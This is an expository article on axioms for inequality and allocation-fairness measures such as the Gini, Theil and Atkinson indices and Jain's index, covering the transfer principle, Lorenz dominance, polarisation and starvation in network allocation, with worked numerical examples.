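# Axioms for measures of inequality and allocation fairness

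## What inequality and fairness measures do, and what an axiom asks of them

A measure of inequality is a function that takes a list of amounts, one for each person, and returns a number for how unevenly the total is divided among them. Economists apply such measures to incomes, wealth and consumption, and network engineers apply closely related ones to bandwidth, processor time and other shared resources. The list, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), is called an *allocation*, and none of its amounts is negative. The analyst decides what the amounts stand for (income before or after tax, throughput or delay) before applying any formula.

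An *inequality measure* is zero when everyone has the same amount and larger when the allocation is more unequal. A *fairness measure* is larger when the allocation is fairer, and usually highest at equality. Economists mostly use inequality measures and engineers mostly use fairness measures, so an increase can mean more inequality in one field and more fairness in the other. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), which describes measures from both fields in a common form, has to reverse the economists' Theil index so that higher values mean a fairer allocation before comparing it with the engineers' index.

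There are many such measures, and they can rank the same distributions differently. One way to choose among them is to state the conditions a good measure should meet, called axioms, and check which measures meet them. In economics the practice goes back to Hugh Dalton, who in 1920 tested the measures of his day against the idea that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one should reduce inequality. In 1970 Anthony Atkinson derived an index from an explicit judgement about how much total income a society would give up for equality, and Amartya Sen's book *On Economic Inequality* (1973) surveyed both the measures and the axioms.

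The networking line of research began later, in 1984, when Rajendra Jain, Dah-Ming Chiu and William Hawe, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, objected that the fairness measures then used for computer networks either suited only one application or behaved badly. Variance, for example, becomes 10,000 times larger when the same allocation is stated in cents instead of dollars. They proposed the measure now called Jain's index. Axioms followed 25 years later in a preprint, *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* (2009). In a subsequent conference paper, *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010) stated five axioms and built a family of measures that satisfy them. Its special cases include Jain's index and entropy.

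### One allocation, six scores

Suppose four people receive 1, 2, 3 and 6. The total is 12 and the mean, μ, is 3. Their shares of the total are 1/12, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2.

| Measure | Formula | Value for (1, 2, 3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | Σ (2i − n − 1)·xᵢ / (n²μ), amounts in rising order | 0.333 |
| Theil index | (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)·ln(xᵢ/μ) | 0.187 |
| Mean log deviation | (1/n) Σ ln(μ/xᵢ) | 0.203 |
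| GE(2) | (1/2n) Σ [(xᵢ/μ)² − 1] | 0.194 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 1 − (x₁·x₂·…·xₙ)^(1/n) / μ | 0.184 |
| Jain's index | (Σ xᵢ)² / (n Σ xᵢ²) | 0.72 |

Only Jain's index is a fairness measure; the other five measure inequality.

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people, divided by twice the mean. The six pairs here have gaps of 1, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, which add up to 16. Counting each pair in both directions and each person once against themselves, the average gap is 32/16 = 2, and 2 divided by 6 is 0.333. (The same number is also an area on the Lorenz curve, a graph of the share that the poorest part of the population holds.)

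The Theil index comes from information theory. The entropy of a list of shares, −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, is highest when the shares are equal, and for four people that maximum is ln 4 = 1.386. The shares in the example have an entropy of 1.199, and the Theil index is the difference, 0.187. The mean log deviation also uses logarithms but averages over people rather than units of income, so an income of 1 adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the sum and an income of 6 subtracts ln 2 = 0.69.

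GE(2) is half the squared coefficient of variation, or half the variance divided by the square of the mean. Jain's index equals 1/(1 + 2·GE(2)), which is 1/1.389 here.

Atkinson's index can be read as the fraction of the total that a society could give up in exchange for equality without lowering its welfare. If the society measures welfare by the geometric mean, which is 2.45 for this allocation, giving everybody exactly 2.45 would be just as good and would take 9.80 units instead of 12, so the index is 0.184. For any ε above zero except 1, the index is 1 − [(1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)), and a larger ε puts more weight on the poorest. With ε = 1, it equals 1 − e^(−MLD), where MLD is the mean log deviation, so the two measures always rank allocations in the same order.

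Each measure has its own scale, so a value of 0.203 on one measure can't be meaningfully compared with 0.187 on another. We can instead compare how the two measures rank two allocations.

### When the measures disagree

If the same 12 units go to four people as y = (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4), three people are nearly equal and the fourth is much poorer than anyone was before. Four measures rate y as more equal than the earlier allocation. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.333 to 0.229, the Theil index from 0.187 to 0.162, and GE(2) from 0.194 to 0.118, while Jain's index rises from 0.72 to 0.809. But y is less equal by the mean log deviation, which rises from 0.203 to 0.266, and by the Atkinson index, which rises from 0.184 to 0.233.

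The measures disagree because they give more weight to different parts of the distribution. GE(2) and Jain's index square the amounts, so the largest one dominates, and replacing a 6 with a 4 improves the result a great deal. The mean log deviation uses a logarithm, which magnifies differences between small amounts. The person with 0.5 adds ln 6 = 1.79 to the sum, more than the improvement higher up can offset. Choosing one of these formulas means taking a position, possibly without noticing, on whether the top or the bottom matters more.

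Even when two measures rank allocations in the same order, they can differ greatly on how much fairer one is than another. Lan's encyclopedia article *Fairness* compares the allocations (1, 2, 3) and (1, 10, 100). The smallest amount divided by the largest is 0.33 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the first is 33 times as fair by that measure. Jain's index is 0.86 for the first and 0.41 for the second, which makes the first only about twice as fair.

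Philosophers run into the same problem without using formulas. Wei (2025), in *Measure of Morality*, asks which is worse for equality, (10, 10, 10, 1) or (10, 1, 1, 1). Equalising either list means moving 6.75 units, but this counts more heavily against (10, 1, 1, 1), where it is 52 per cent of the total, than against (10, 10, 10, 1), where it is 22 per cent. Yet Wei also finds something especially bad in (10, 10, 10, 1), where one person carries the whole burden while everyone else lives well. Atkinson's index can match either reaction, depending on ε. With ε = 1, (10, 1, 1, 1) is more unequal, at 0.453 against 0.274. With ε = 2, the lists tie exactly, at 0.603. With ε = 3, (10, 10, 10, 1) is more unequal, at 0.746 against 0.645. A person torn between the two lists is therefore, in effect, unsure about ε, which seems more useful than being unsure about "equality" in general.

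Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness*, study a broad class of measures that depend on absolute gaps, including the range and the standard deviation. They show that for two people every measure in the class is a constant times the gap |x₁ − x₂|, so all of them rank allocations the same way. With three or more people, the measures can rank allocations differently.

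### Two families of measures

Several of the formulas in the table belong to one family, the *generalised entropy class*, with a parameter α:

GE(α) = (1 / (n·α(α − 1))) · Σ [(xᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

At α = 2, the formula gives the GE(2) in the table. It is undefined at α = 1 and α = 0, where the denominator is zero, but its limits there are the Theil index and the mean log deviation, respectively. The measure is sensitive to very high amounts when α is large and to very low amounts when α is small. The Gini coefficient is not in this class. Economists favour the class because each of its measures splits neatly into inequality within groups and inequality between them.

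The family of Lan and co-authors has a parameter β. Write sᵢ for user i's share of the total. Then

f_β(x) = sign(1 − β) · [Σ sᵢ^(1−β)]^(1/β)

where sign(1 − β) is +1 for β below 1 and −1 for β above 1. Joe-Wong, Sen and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-Resource Allocation*, multiply this by a power of the total, so that an allocation can also earn credit for handing out more; without that factor only the shares count.

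For x = (1, 2, 3, 6) and β = −1, the bracket is the sum of the squared shares, 50/144, and the outer power inverts it to give 2.88, which is four times Jain's index. As β tends to 0, the value tends to e raised to the entropy of the shares, e^1.199 = 3.32.

These values can be read as an *effective number* of equally served users. If k users split everything equally and the rest get nothing, each of the k has a share of 1/k. The bracket is then k·(1/k)^(1−β) = k^β, and raising it to the power 1/β gives k. This works for every β below 1 (at β = 0, in the limit). A value of 2.88 therefore means that the allocation is as fair, by the standard of β = −1, as an equal split among 2.88 users. For four users, the value cannot exceed 4.

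Jain, Chiu and Hawe had already noticed this for their own index. If someone has 20 dollars to divide among 100 people and gives 2 dollars each to ten of them, Jain's index is 0.10, the fraction of people who got something. They thought that the mean raised to the power r, divided by the average of the xᵢ^r, met all their requirements for any r above 1. They chose r = 2 because this allocation otherwise scores 0.1^(r−1), which for r = 3 is 0.01 and hard to interpret. The outer power in f_β removes that objection by taking the (r−1)th root. With r = 3 the running example scores 0.429. Its square root is 0.655, and multiplying by four gives 2.62, which is f_β at β = −2.

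This reading applies only below β = 1. At β = 1 the formula just counts the users, which makes every allocation among n users equally fair, so Joe-Wong and colleagues set this case aside as trivial. Above 1 the values are negative, and an equal split among n users scores −n. At β = 2, for instance, the running example scores −4.90 and an equal split among four users scores −4, so the equal split still scores higher.

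Joe-Wong and colleagues point out that an equal allocation is the best one for every β other than 1, but that different values of β rank unequal allocations differently. For example, as β → 0, the allocation y = (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4) scores higher than the running example, 3.40 to 3.32, but at β = 0.5 the running example scores higher, 3.63 to 3.61.

The two families are closer than their histories suggest. A little algebra gives

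f_β(x) = sign(1 − β) · n · [1 + β(β − 1)·GE(1 − β)]^(1/β)

for β other than 0 and 1. For a fixed number of people, then, ranking allocations by f_β amounts to ranking them by GE(1 − β) in reverse. At β = −1 the partner is GE(2), and in the limit β → 0 it is the Theil index. The mean log deviation is the odd one out: its partner would be β = 1, where f_β no longer tells allocations apart.

The meaning of a value of β depends on which formula is used. In *Fairness*, Lan writes the family differently, with sign(−1 − β) in front, −β as the exponent on the shares, and a weight for each user. With equal weights, β = −1 then makes the bracket constant, because the shares add up to one, and β = −2 gives the squared shares of Jain's index.

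### What an axiom is

An axiom in this field is a condition on the measure that applies to all allocations. For example, *anonymity*, also called symmetry, requires that the measure stay the same when people swap amounts, so (1, 2, 3, 6) and (6, 1, 3, 2) must get the same score. All six measures in the table satisfy anonymity because each one either sums over people or sorts them first.

Anonymity prevents a measure from considering anything about who the people are, including what they need, deserve or have paid. There are two common ways to take such differences into account. One is to adjust the amounts before applying the measure. Jain, Chiu and Hawe consider two customers, one of whom pays twice as much as the other. They halve that customer's amount before applying the index, so a split of two-thirds to one-third scores a perfect 1. The other way is to give up anonymity and build weights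 into the measure. *Measuring fairness* (Lan and Chiang, 2011) does this with a family of measures that has both symmetric and asymmetric members.

*Normalisation* fixes a measure's value at equality. Tsang and Shehadeh require that the measure is never negative and that it is zero if, and only if, everyone has the same amount. The choice of zero is a convention, since Jain's index is 1 at equality and f_β with β below 1 is n. The "only if" is substantive, because it rules out measures that are also zero for some unequal allocations. For example, the number of people who get nothing is zero for (1, 2, 3, 6), as it would be for an equal split, so it fails.

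Some axioms are value judgements, which a person may reject on moral grounds without making a mathematical mistake. Examples are anonymity and Dalton's principle that a transfer from richer to poorer lowers inequality. Other axioms are technical. The usual example is continuity, which requires that the score not jump when an amount changes very slightly. Tsang and Shehadeh defend it partly because continuous functions are often easier to optimise.

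### What a characterisation theorem proves

Showing that a formula satisfies some axioms is usually routine. A *characterisation theorem* also proves the converse, that any function satisfying the axioms must have that formula or belong to the same family of formulas. Jain, Chiu and Hawe had a list of requirements but no such theorem, so they were left with a choice of r.

Tsang and Shehadeh prove a theorem of this kind that is simple enough to follow on the running example. It covers measures computed by ranking people from poorest to richest, multiplying each person's amount by a weight for that person's rank, and adding up the results. The weights sum to zero and never decrease with rank. A measure has this form if and only if it satisfies four axioms: normalisation, the transfer principle, the condition that doubling every amount doubles the measure, and "proportional adjustment". Proportional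 adjustment means that if one person's amount rises without that person overtaking anybody, the measure changes at a fixed rate for that person's rank.

The axioms force the formula, as an example with four people shows. Suppose their rates, from lowest rank to highest, are −6, −2, 2 and 6. Start from (1, 1, 1, 1), where normalisation sets the measure to 0. Raising the top person from 1 to 6 adds 5 × 6 = 30, raising the next from 1 to 3 adds 2 × 2 = 4, and raising the next from 1 to 2 adds 1 × (−2) = −2. The measure of (1, 2, 3, 6) therefore has to be 32, and the same method determines the measure of every other allocation. Normalisation also makes the rates sum to zero, because raising everyone by the same amount from (1, 1, 1, 1) must leave the measure at 0. The transfer principle prevents the rates from falling as rank rises.

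The number 32 is the sum of all the gaps, each counted in both directions, and dividing it by 2n²μ = 96 gives the Gini coefficient. The rates −1, 0, 0 and 1 satisfy the same axioms but give the range, 6 − 1 = 5. The theorem therefore identifies a class of measures, and choosing one of them requires a further argument.

Other theorems allow fewer measures. *The Landscape of Fairness* (2025), on how users experience network quality, has five axioms that only one measure satisfies: the gap between the entropy of the shares and its maximum. This is again the Theil index, which is 0.187 for (1, 2, 3, 6). As is standard in such results, the measure is unique only up to rescaling and adding a constant. Using logarithms to base 2, for example, changes the gap to 0.270 but leaves every comparison the same. As Tsang and Shehadeh restate the theorem of Lan and co-authors, its axioms fix a unique measure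 for each way of averaging over groups, and averaging with power functions gives the f_β family.

These theorems shift the argument from the measures to the axioms, but they don't show that the axioms are right. Someone who objects to the Theil index, for example, has to say which of the five axioms in *The Landscape of Fairness* they reject.

It is not always obvious which axiom contains the value judgement. Proportional adjustment means that the effect of a person's gain depends only on their rank, not on how much they already have, though it looks like a technical requirement that the formula be linear. For example, giving one more unit to the third-poorest of four people adds 2 to the sum of gaps in both (1, 2, 3, 6) and (1, 2, 30, 60), even though that person has fifteen times as much as the next one down in the second case. Many people would want to argue about whether the two gains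 should count equally.

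## The transfer principle

Under the *transfer principle*, or Pigou–Dalton principle, inequality falls when a richer person gives part of what they have to a poorer person and does not end up the poorer of the two. Arthur Pigou proposed it in 1912 for a society of two people, and Dalton extended it to larger populations in 1920. Cowell and Ebert (2004) point out in *Complaints and inequality* that the two-person case is straightforward but critics have found Dalton's extension too strong. In a larger population, a transfer also changes how the giver and the receiver stand relative to everyone else.

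Suppose person i has more than person j and gives j an amount δ, at most half the gap between them, while nobody else's amount changes. The strict transfer principle requires an inequality measure to fall and a fairness measure to rise. The weak form requires only that inequality not rise and fairness not fall. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, calls such a transfer "non-leaky" (the receiver gains everything the giver loses) and "non-rank-switching".

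Moving one unit from the richest to the poorest person turns (1, 2, 3, 6) into (2, 2, 3, 5), and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.333 to 0.208. The range satisfies only the weak form, because it stays at 5 if the person with 3 in the original distribution gives half a unit to the person with 2. All six measures introduced earlier satisfy the strict form as long as everyone has something. If anyone has nothing, the Atkinson index with ε = 1 equals 1 regardless of transfers among the others, so it too satisfies only the weak form. With two users and a total of one, the weak form implies f(1, 0) ≤ f(½, ½) for a fairness measure f, which is the starvation axiom.

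### Lorenz curves and majorization

In 1905 Max Lorenz proposed ranking n people from poorest to richest and plotting the share of the total held by the poorest k people against k/n. An equal allocation gives a straight diagonal, and an unequal one gives a curve below it. Goel, Meyerson and Weber (2009), in *Fair welfare maximization*, quote his rule for reading the graph: "as the bow is bent, concentration increases."

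| Allocation | Poorest 1 | Poorest 2 | Poorest 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 6) | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 4, 4) | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 |
| (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4) | 0.042 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 |

One allocation *Lorenz-dominates* another if its Lorenz curve is never below the other's and is above it at some point. Here (2, 2, 4, 4) dominates (1, 2, 3, 6).

Mathematicians describe the same relation without a graph. A list *majorizes* another with the same total if, for every k, its k largest amounts add up to at least as much as the other's k largest. The majorizing list is the more unequal one. A function is *Schur-convex*, after Issai Schur, if it never gives a majorizing list a lower value than the list it majorizes. For allocations with the same total, an inequality measure is Schur-convex exactly when it satisfies anonymity and the weak transfer principle. A fairness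 measure has to be *Schur-concave*, meaning that it never gives a majorizing list a higher value than the list it majorizes.

If x and y have the same total, a series of equalising transfers can turn x into y, ignoring who holds which amount, exactly when y's Lorenz curve is nowhere below x's. This theorem goes back to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1929.

One direction is easy because a transfer from a richer to a poorer person never reduces the total held by the poorest k people. For the other direction, we sort both lists from poorest to richest and build the transfers one at a time. At each step, the poorest person who has more than the target for their rank gives to the nearest poorer person who has less than theirs. The amount is the smaller of the excess and the shortfall. To get from (1, 2, 3, 6) to (2, 2, 4, 4), the person with 6 gives one unit to the person with 3, which makes (1,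 2, 4, 5), and then one unit to the person with 1. Each step brings at least one person exactly to the target, so n people never need more than n − 1 transfers.

The theorem's third equivalent condition is that, for every convex function φ, the sum of φ(yᵢ) is no larger than the sum of φ(xᵢ). Probability theorists extend this condition from lists to distributions of any kind and call it the convex order. In *Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality*, Cascos and Tarsia (2026) require their new indices to be consistent with this order.

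Atkinson gave the result a moral interpretation in 1970. As Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) explain, he showed that one distribution Lorenz-dominates another precisely when every social welfare function in a whole class ranks the first higher. This was surprising because economists had mostly seen the Lorenz curve as a way to describe inequality, not to judge it. Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett later dropped his assumption that welfare is a sum over people, and Shorrocks extended the criterion to distributions with different totals by comparing the amounts held by the poorest k people instead of their shares. The ordinary Lorenz curves of (2, 2, 3, 9) and (1, 2, 3, 6) cross, but Shorrocks's criterion ranks the first higher because its poorest one, two, three and four people all hold more.

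### When Lorenz curves cross

The Lorenz curves of the allocations (1, 2, 3, 6) and (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4) also cross, because the poorest person has a larger share in the first, while the poorest two together have a larger share in the second. No series of equalising transfers leads from either allocation to the other, so the transfer principle doesn't rank them. The convex-function condition implies that whenever two Lorenz curves cross, some measures that satisfy the principle disagree about which allocation is more unequal, as the Gini coefficient and the mean log deviation do here.

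Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti write in *Weak orderings for intersecting Lorenz curves* that Lorenz curves intersect in most cases, so they look for weaker criteria that put more emphasis on one end of the distribution. Dominance is still useful when it holds, because everyone who accepts the transfer principle must then agree on the ranking. Beach and Davidson (2025) provide statistical tests for dominance and apply them to Canadian census data.

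Goel and colleagues try to rank every pair of allocations without choosing a welfare function. They consider all symmetric, increasing, concave welfare functions that are zero when everyone has nothing. For each function, they divide the allocation's welfare by the highest welfare attainable, and the allocation's score is the lowest of these ratios. The score is informative when resources are lost on the way or cost more to deliver to some people, as with irrigation water for scattered farms. But if a planner can divide a fixed total in any way, the score reduces to the poorest person's amount divided by the mean, which is 0.33 for (1, 2, 3, 6) and 0.17 for (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4). In that case, the ranking considers only the worst-off person, which is a strong position even though the method was meant to avoid choosing one.

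### Measures that fail

The variance of logarithms is widely used but violates the transfer principle. Suppose eight people have 1 each and two others have 20 and 40. The variance of the logarithms is 1.811. If the person with 40 gives 10 to the person with 20, both have 30, and the variance rises to 1.851. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.712 to 0.682, as the principle requires.

Giving someone with amount x a little more changes the variance at the rate (2/n)·(ln x − m)/x, where m is the mean of the logarithms. For the principle to hold, this rate would have to keep rising with x, so that taking a unit from a richer person always lowers the variance by more than giving it to a poorer person raises it. Instead, the rate rises only until x reaches 5.3, which is e (about 2.72) times the geometric mean, and then falls. The quantity (ln x − m)/x is 0.116 at 20 but only 0.076 at 40. Logarithms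 compress differences among the rich so much that the measure mostly reflects how far the two rich people, together, are from everyone else.

The variance of logarithms can rise even when a rich person gives to one of the poorest. In an exercise in the textbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, the richest person gives 20 units to one of the poorest, which changes the distribution from (1, 1, 1, 1, 41) to (1, 1, 1, 21, 21) and raises the variance of logarithms from 2.206 to 2.225. Economists knew about such cases but thought they hardly mattered. In *Lorenz Dominance and the Variance of Logarithms*, Ok and Foster (1997) found that the measure's disagreement with the Lorenz criterion can be extremely large and that the likelihood of disagreement is "far from negligible".

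Quantile ratios compare the incomes at two points in the ranking, such as the 90th and 10th percentiles, so many transfers leave them unchanged. Suppose ten people have incomes of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the measure is the ninth-lowest income divided by the second-lowest, or 9/2 = 4.5. If the richest person gives one unit to the person with 3, the ratio stays at 4.5. If the person with 2 gives half a unit to the person with 1, the ratio rises to 9/1.5 = 6, which violates even the weak form of the principle.

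### Whether transfers among the poor should count for more

The transfer principle determines whether a transfer raises or lowers inequality, but not by how much. Serge-Christophe Kolm argued that a transfer of a given amount between two people a given gap apart should reduce inequality more when both are poor than when both are rich. A $1,000 transfer from someone with $12,000 to someone with $10,000 would then reduce inequality more than the same transfer from someone with $1,002,000 to someone with $1,000,000.

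In *Transfer Sensitive Inequality Measures*, Shorrocks and Foster (1987) base a general definition of transfer sensitivity on a pair of simultaneous transfers, an equalising one low in the distribution and a disequalising one higher up. In their main case, the two transfers leave the variance unchanged. For example, in (1, 3, 5, 5), the person with 3 gives one unit to the person with 1, and one of the people with 5 gives one unit to the other. The result is (2, 2, 4, 6), where the mean is still 3.5 and the sum of squares is still 60. A *transfer-sensitive* measure must show less inequality after this change. The Theil index falls from 0.132 to 0.109, and the mean log deviation falls from 0.173 to 0.112. GE(2) and Jain's index don't change, because they depend only on the mean and the variance. The Gini coefficient stays at 0.25, because its response to a transfer depends on the two people's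 ranks and not on how much they have.

Measures in the generalised entropy class are transfer-sensitive when α is below 2. Those in the f_β family are transfer-sensitive when β is above −1, except in the trivial case β = 1. Jain's index is on the boundary, at β = −1, so it gives a gap between two heavily served users the same weight as an equal gap between two barely served ones.

Transfer sensitivity strengthens the transfer principle and ranks some pairs of allocations whose Lorenz curves cross. If two allocations have the same mean and their Lorenz curves cross once, every transfer-sensitive measure ranks the one that is better for the poorest as less unequal, provided that its variance is no higher. This can't settle the running comparison, because (1, 2, 3, 6) is better for the poorest but has the higher variance. Transfer sensitivity is easier to reject than the transfer principle.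 Someone who worries about inequality because great fortunes buy political influence has no reason to think that gaps near the bottom matter more than gaps near the top.

### Polarisation and stratification

Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray raised a different difficulty in 1994. Suppose ten groups of equal size have incomes of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. If the lower five groups equalise their incomes among themselves, and the upper five do the same, half the population ends up at 3 and half at 8. Every step is an equalising transfer, so every measure that satisfies the strict principle must fall, and the Gini coefficient drops from 0.30 to 0.23. Yet the society has split into two camps with nobody between them, and many people would expect more conflict.

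Their measure of polarisation adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups, but gives extra weight to large groups, on the theory that people identify with others like themselves:

P = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ^(1+a) · πⱼ · |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here πᵢ is the fraction of people with income yᵢ. At a = 0 the measure is the average gap between two people, which falls from 3.3 to 2.5 in the example. At a = 1 the measure rises from 0.33 to 1.25. The exponent therefore separates polarisation from inequality.

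The same kind of trade-off appears within a single family of indices in *Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (Hippeläinen, 2026). These indices measure how sharply the Lorenz curve bends, since a sharp bend marks a gap between classes. A parameter α sets how heavily sharp bends are penalised. At α = 0, the bends inside the curve cancel out, and the index depends only on the slopes at the two ends, which equal the lowest and highest incomes divided by the mean. The index then satisfies the weak form of the transfer principle, but a transfer within the middle class may leave it unchanged. When α is above zero, even the weak form can fail. Hippeläinen compares the smooth Lorenz curve L(p) = p³ with the curve of a two-class society, in which the poorer half have about half the mean income and the richer half about one and a half times the mean. The two-class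 curve Lorenz-dominates the smooth one and has a Gini coefficient of about 0.25, compared with 0.5. But its maximum curvature is about 6.1, compared with 1.8, so the index ranks it as worse when α is large enough.

These examples count against the transfer principle only if inequality and polarisation are the same thing. Economists who study polarisation, including those who built the measures, generally treat it as a separate quantity, and Hippeläinen writes that for α above zero the index is a combined measure and not a pure measure of inequality. It seems better to report inequality and polarisation separately, because a reader of the combined index can't tell whether the poor have fallen further behind or the middle has shrunk. The objection does hold against treating a falling Gini coefficient as evidence that social tension is falling.

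### Complaints

The philosopher Larry Temkin, in work from 1986 and 1993, treats inequality as the sum of the *complaints* that worse-off people have about their position, whether or not they feel aggrieved. A person's complaint might depend on how far they are below the best-off person, below each person who is better off, or below the average. The sum can be unweighted or give larger complaints more weight.

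Cowell and Ebert turn the first version into a formula. With amounts in rising order,

T(x) = [Σ wₖ · (xₙ − xₖ)^e]^(1/e)

where the sum runs over everyone but the best-off person, the weights wₖ are positive and add up to one, and e is above zero. A transfer from a single richest person to anybody else always lowers T. Transfers among the complainants are another matter. In (1, 2, 3, 6) the complaints are 5, 4 and 3. If the person with 3 gives half a unit to the person with 2, they become 5, 3.5 and 3.5. With equal weights and e = 1, T is 4 both before and after. With e = 2 it falls from 4.08 to 4.06, and with e = ½ it rises from 3.96 to 3.97. Cowell and Ebert prove that the full principle holds only if e is above 1 and the weights never increase with rank, or if e equals 1 and the weights strictly decrease with rank.

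So the conflict depends on which complaints count and how they add up. If a person can complain about everyone who is better off, adding up the complaints leads to the absolute Gini coefficient (the Gini coefficient times the mean), which satisfies the principle. Temkin suggests that larger complaints should weigh more, which points towards e above 1. The version that conflicts with the principle counts only the distance to the top and treats a large complaint as no worse than several small ones with the same sum.

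The thought behind it still has some merit. When the person with 3 gives half a unit to the person with 2, the gap between the giver and the richest grows from 3 to 3.5, and the gap between the receiver and the poorest grows from 1 to 1.5. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, argue that Pigou and Dalton left room for several readings of the principle and that the modern one may not match how people perceive inequality, as later questionnaires also suggest. Chateauneuf and Moyes (2005), in *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou-Dalton Condition*, study more cautious rankings, including one that counts inequality as lower only if no gap between adjacent incomes has grown. They show that rank-weighted measures can distinguish such views from the Lorenz ranking, whereas measures that add up a function of each person's income can't. The cautious rankings,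 however, leave even more pairs of allocations unranked.

Adler defends the full principle using claims instead of complaints. Each person has a claim to whichever distribution makes them better off, and other things being equal, the worse-off person's claim is stronger. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer, one person gains exactly what the other loses and nobody else is affected, so only those two people have claims. Their claims are for equal amounts, so the worse-off person's is stronger. The widening gaps don't count, because they don't change how well off the bystanders are.

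Adler also objects that complaints fit badly with even a minimal Pareto principle, roughly that a change is an improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. Moving from (1, 2, 3, 3) to (1, 2, 3, 6) harms nobody, but it raises the first three people's complaints from 2, 1 and 0 to 5, 4 and 3. This seems less damaging than Adler suggests, since the Gini coefficient also rises, from 0.194 to 0.333. Any inequality measure has this problem if it is used as a complete account of which distribution is better. Cowell and Ebert suggest subtracting a multiple of T from total income, which for two people respects the Pareto principle as long as the multiple is below 1.

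Adler's argument is about the well-being of people who have been equally prudent, and it doesn't automatically apply to money or bandwidth. If the richer person has an expensive illness, a transfer that makes incomes more equal can widen the gap in well-being. An analyst who applies the principle to incomes therefore assumes that the people are alike in the ways that matter, or that someone has already adjusted the incomes for their differences. The principle is also harder to apply in computer networks, because a user who splits a large share among several false names makes the allocation look more equal.

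## Scores that favour or overlook starvation

The *starvation axiom* is much weaker than the transfer principle. For two users, it requires that giving everything to one of them be no fairer than splitting the total equally: f(1, 0) ≤ f(½, ½). Lan lists it last of five axioms, after continuity, homogeneity (another name for scale invariance), saturation and partition. Those four concern how a score responds when an amount changes slightly, when every amount grows in proportion, when more users share equally and when an analyst sorts the users into groups. None of them favours equal shares over unequal ones, so they don't determine whether the score should rise or fall as shares become more equal.

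If a positive score satisfies those four axioms, its reciprocal does too. For example, the effective number of users at β = −1 is 2.88 for (1, 2, 3, 6), and its reciprocal is the sum of the squared shares, 50/144 = 0.347. This sum also splits over groups. If the people with 1 and 2 form one group and the people with 3 and 6 another, the groups hold a quarter and three quarters of the total, so the sum of squares between groups is 1/16 + 9/16 = 0.625. In each group one person has twice as much as the other, which gives 1/9 + 4/9 = 0.556, and 0.625 × 0.556 = 0.347. But the sum of squares is 1 for (1, 0) and only ½ for (½, ½), so using it as a fairness measure would reward starvation. (Economists use the same sum to measure market concentration, where it should be higher for (1, 0).) The starvation axiom rules out the sum of squares as a fairness measure. *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* proves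 that the measures satisfying all the axioms are Schur-concave, so once the direction is right for two users, it is right for any number.

In place of the starvation axiom, the 2010 conference paper by Lan, Kao and colleagues used a stronger one, *monotonicity*. It required that, for two users, fairness rise steadily as the gap between their shares shrinks, which is the transfer principle for a society of two. The starvation axiom compares only the two extremes, (1, 0) and (½, ½). For example, a score equal to the distance between the smaller share and 0.2 satisfies the starvation axiom, since it is 0.2 for (1, 0) and 0.3 for (½, ½). But it drops to zero at (0.8, 0.2), so it violates monotonicity. The other four axioms already exclude scores like this one, so the weaker axiom leads to the same family of measures.

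The weak transfer principle implies the starvation axiom and the matching comparison for n users, because n − 1 transfers of 1/n each lead from one person having everything to equal shares. Consistent with this, Tsang and Shehadeh find that, for a fixed total, every measure in their class is lowest at equal shares and highest when one person has everything. The converse fails. A score of 1 for every allocation satisfies the starvation axiom, so the axiom is a weak requirement on its own.

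### Objectives that starve somebody

Few people would propose the sum of squares as a fairness measure, but engineers often maximise total throughput. Virtamo analyses a row of links, each with capacity 1, in the lecture notes *Teletraffic Theory*. With two links, one long flow crosses both, and each link also carries one short flow. If the long flow gets x, each short flow can get 1 − x.

| Objective | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
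|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total throughput | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| Lowest potential delay | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Max-min fairness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

The total is x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x. Each unit given to the long flow takes two units from the short flows, so the total is highest when the long flow gets nothing. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms, ln x + 2 ln(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/3. Potential delay is the sum of the reciprocals of the rates. Max-min fairness first makes the worst-served flow as well off as possible. One way to find it is to raise all the rates together until a link is full. Here, both links fill when every rate reaches ½.

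These objectives belong to one family with a parameter α, which is 0, 1, 2 and infinity in the four rows. In this network the long flow gets 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)) of a link's capacity. This share is positive for any α above 0, but at α = 0.1 it is about a thousandth.

Total throughput nevertheless satisfies the starvation axiom, since (1, 0) and (½, ½) both add up to 1. The axiom compares only these two lists, which have the same total, whereas the problem in the network comes from comparing lists with different totals. In a data-centre example from Joe-Wong and colleagues, two users need different mixes of memory and processors, and the centre can complete at most 3 jobs. They describe an allocation of 0.17 jobs to the first user and 2.83 to the second as a more efficient alternative to a fairer split of 0.76 and 1.71. Splits of 0.5 and 2.5, or 0 and 3, also fit within the capacity and add up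 to 3, so maximising the total allows the operator to starve the first user but doesn't require it.

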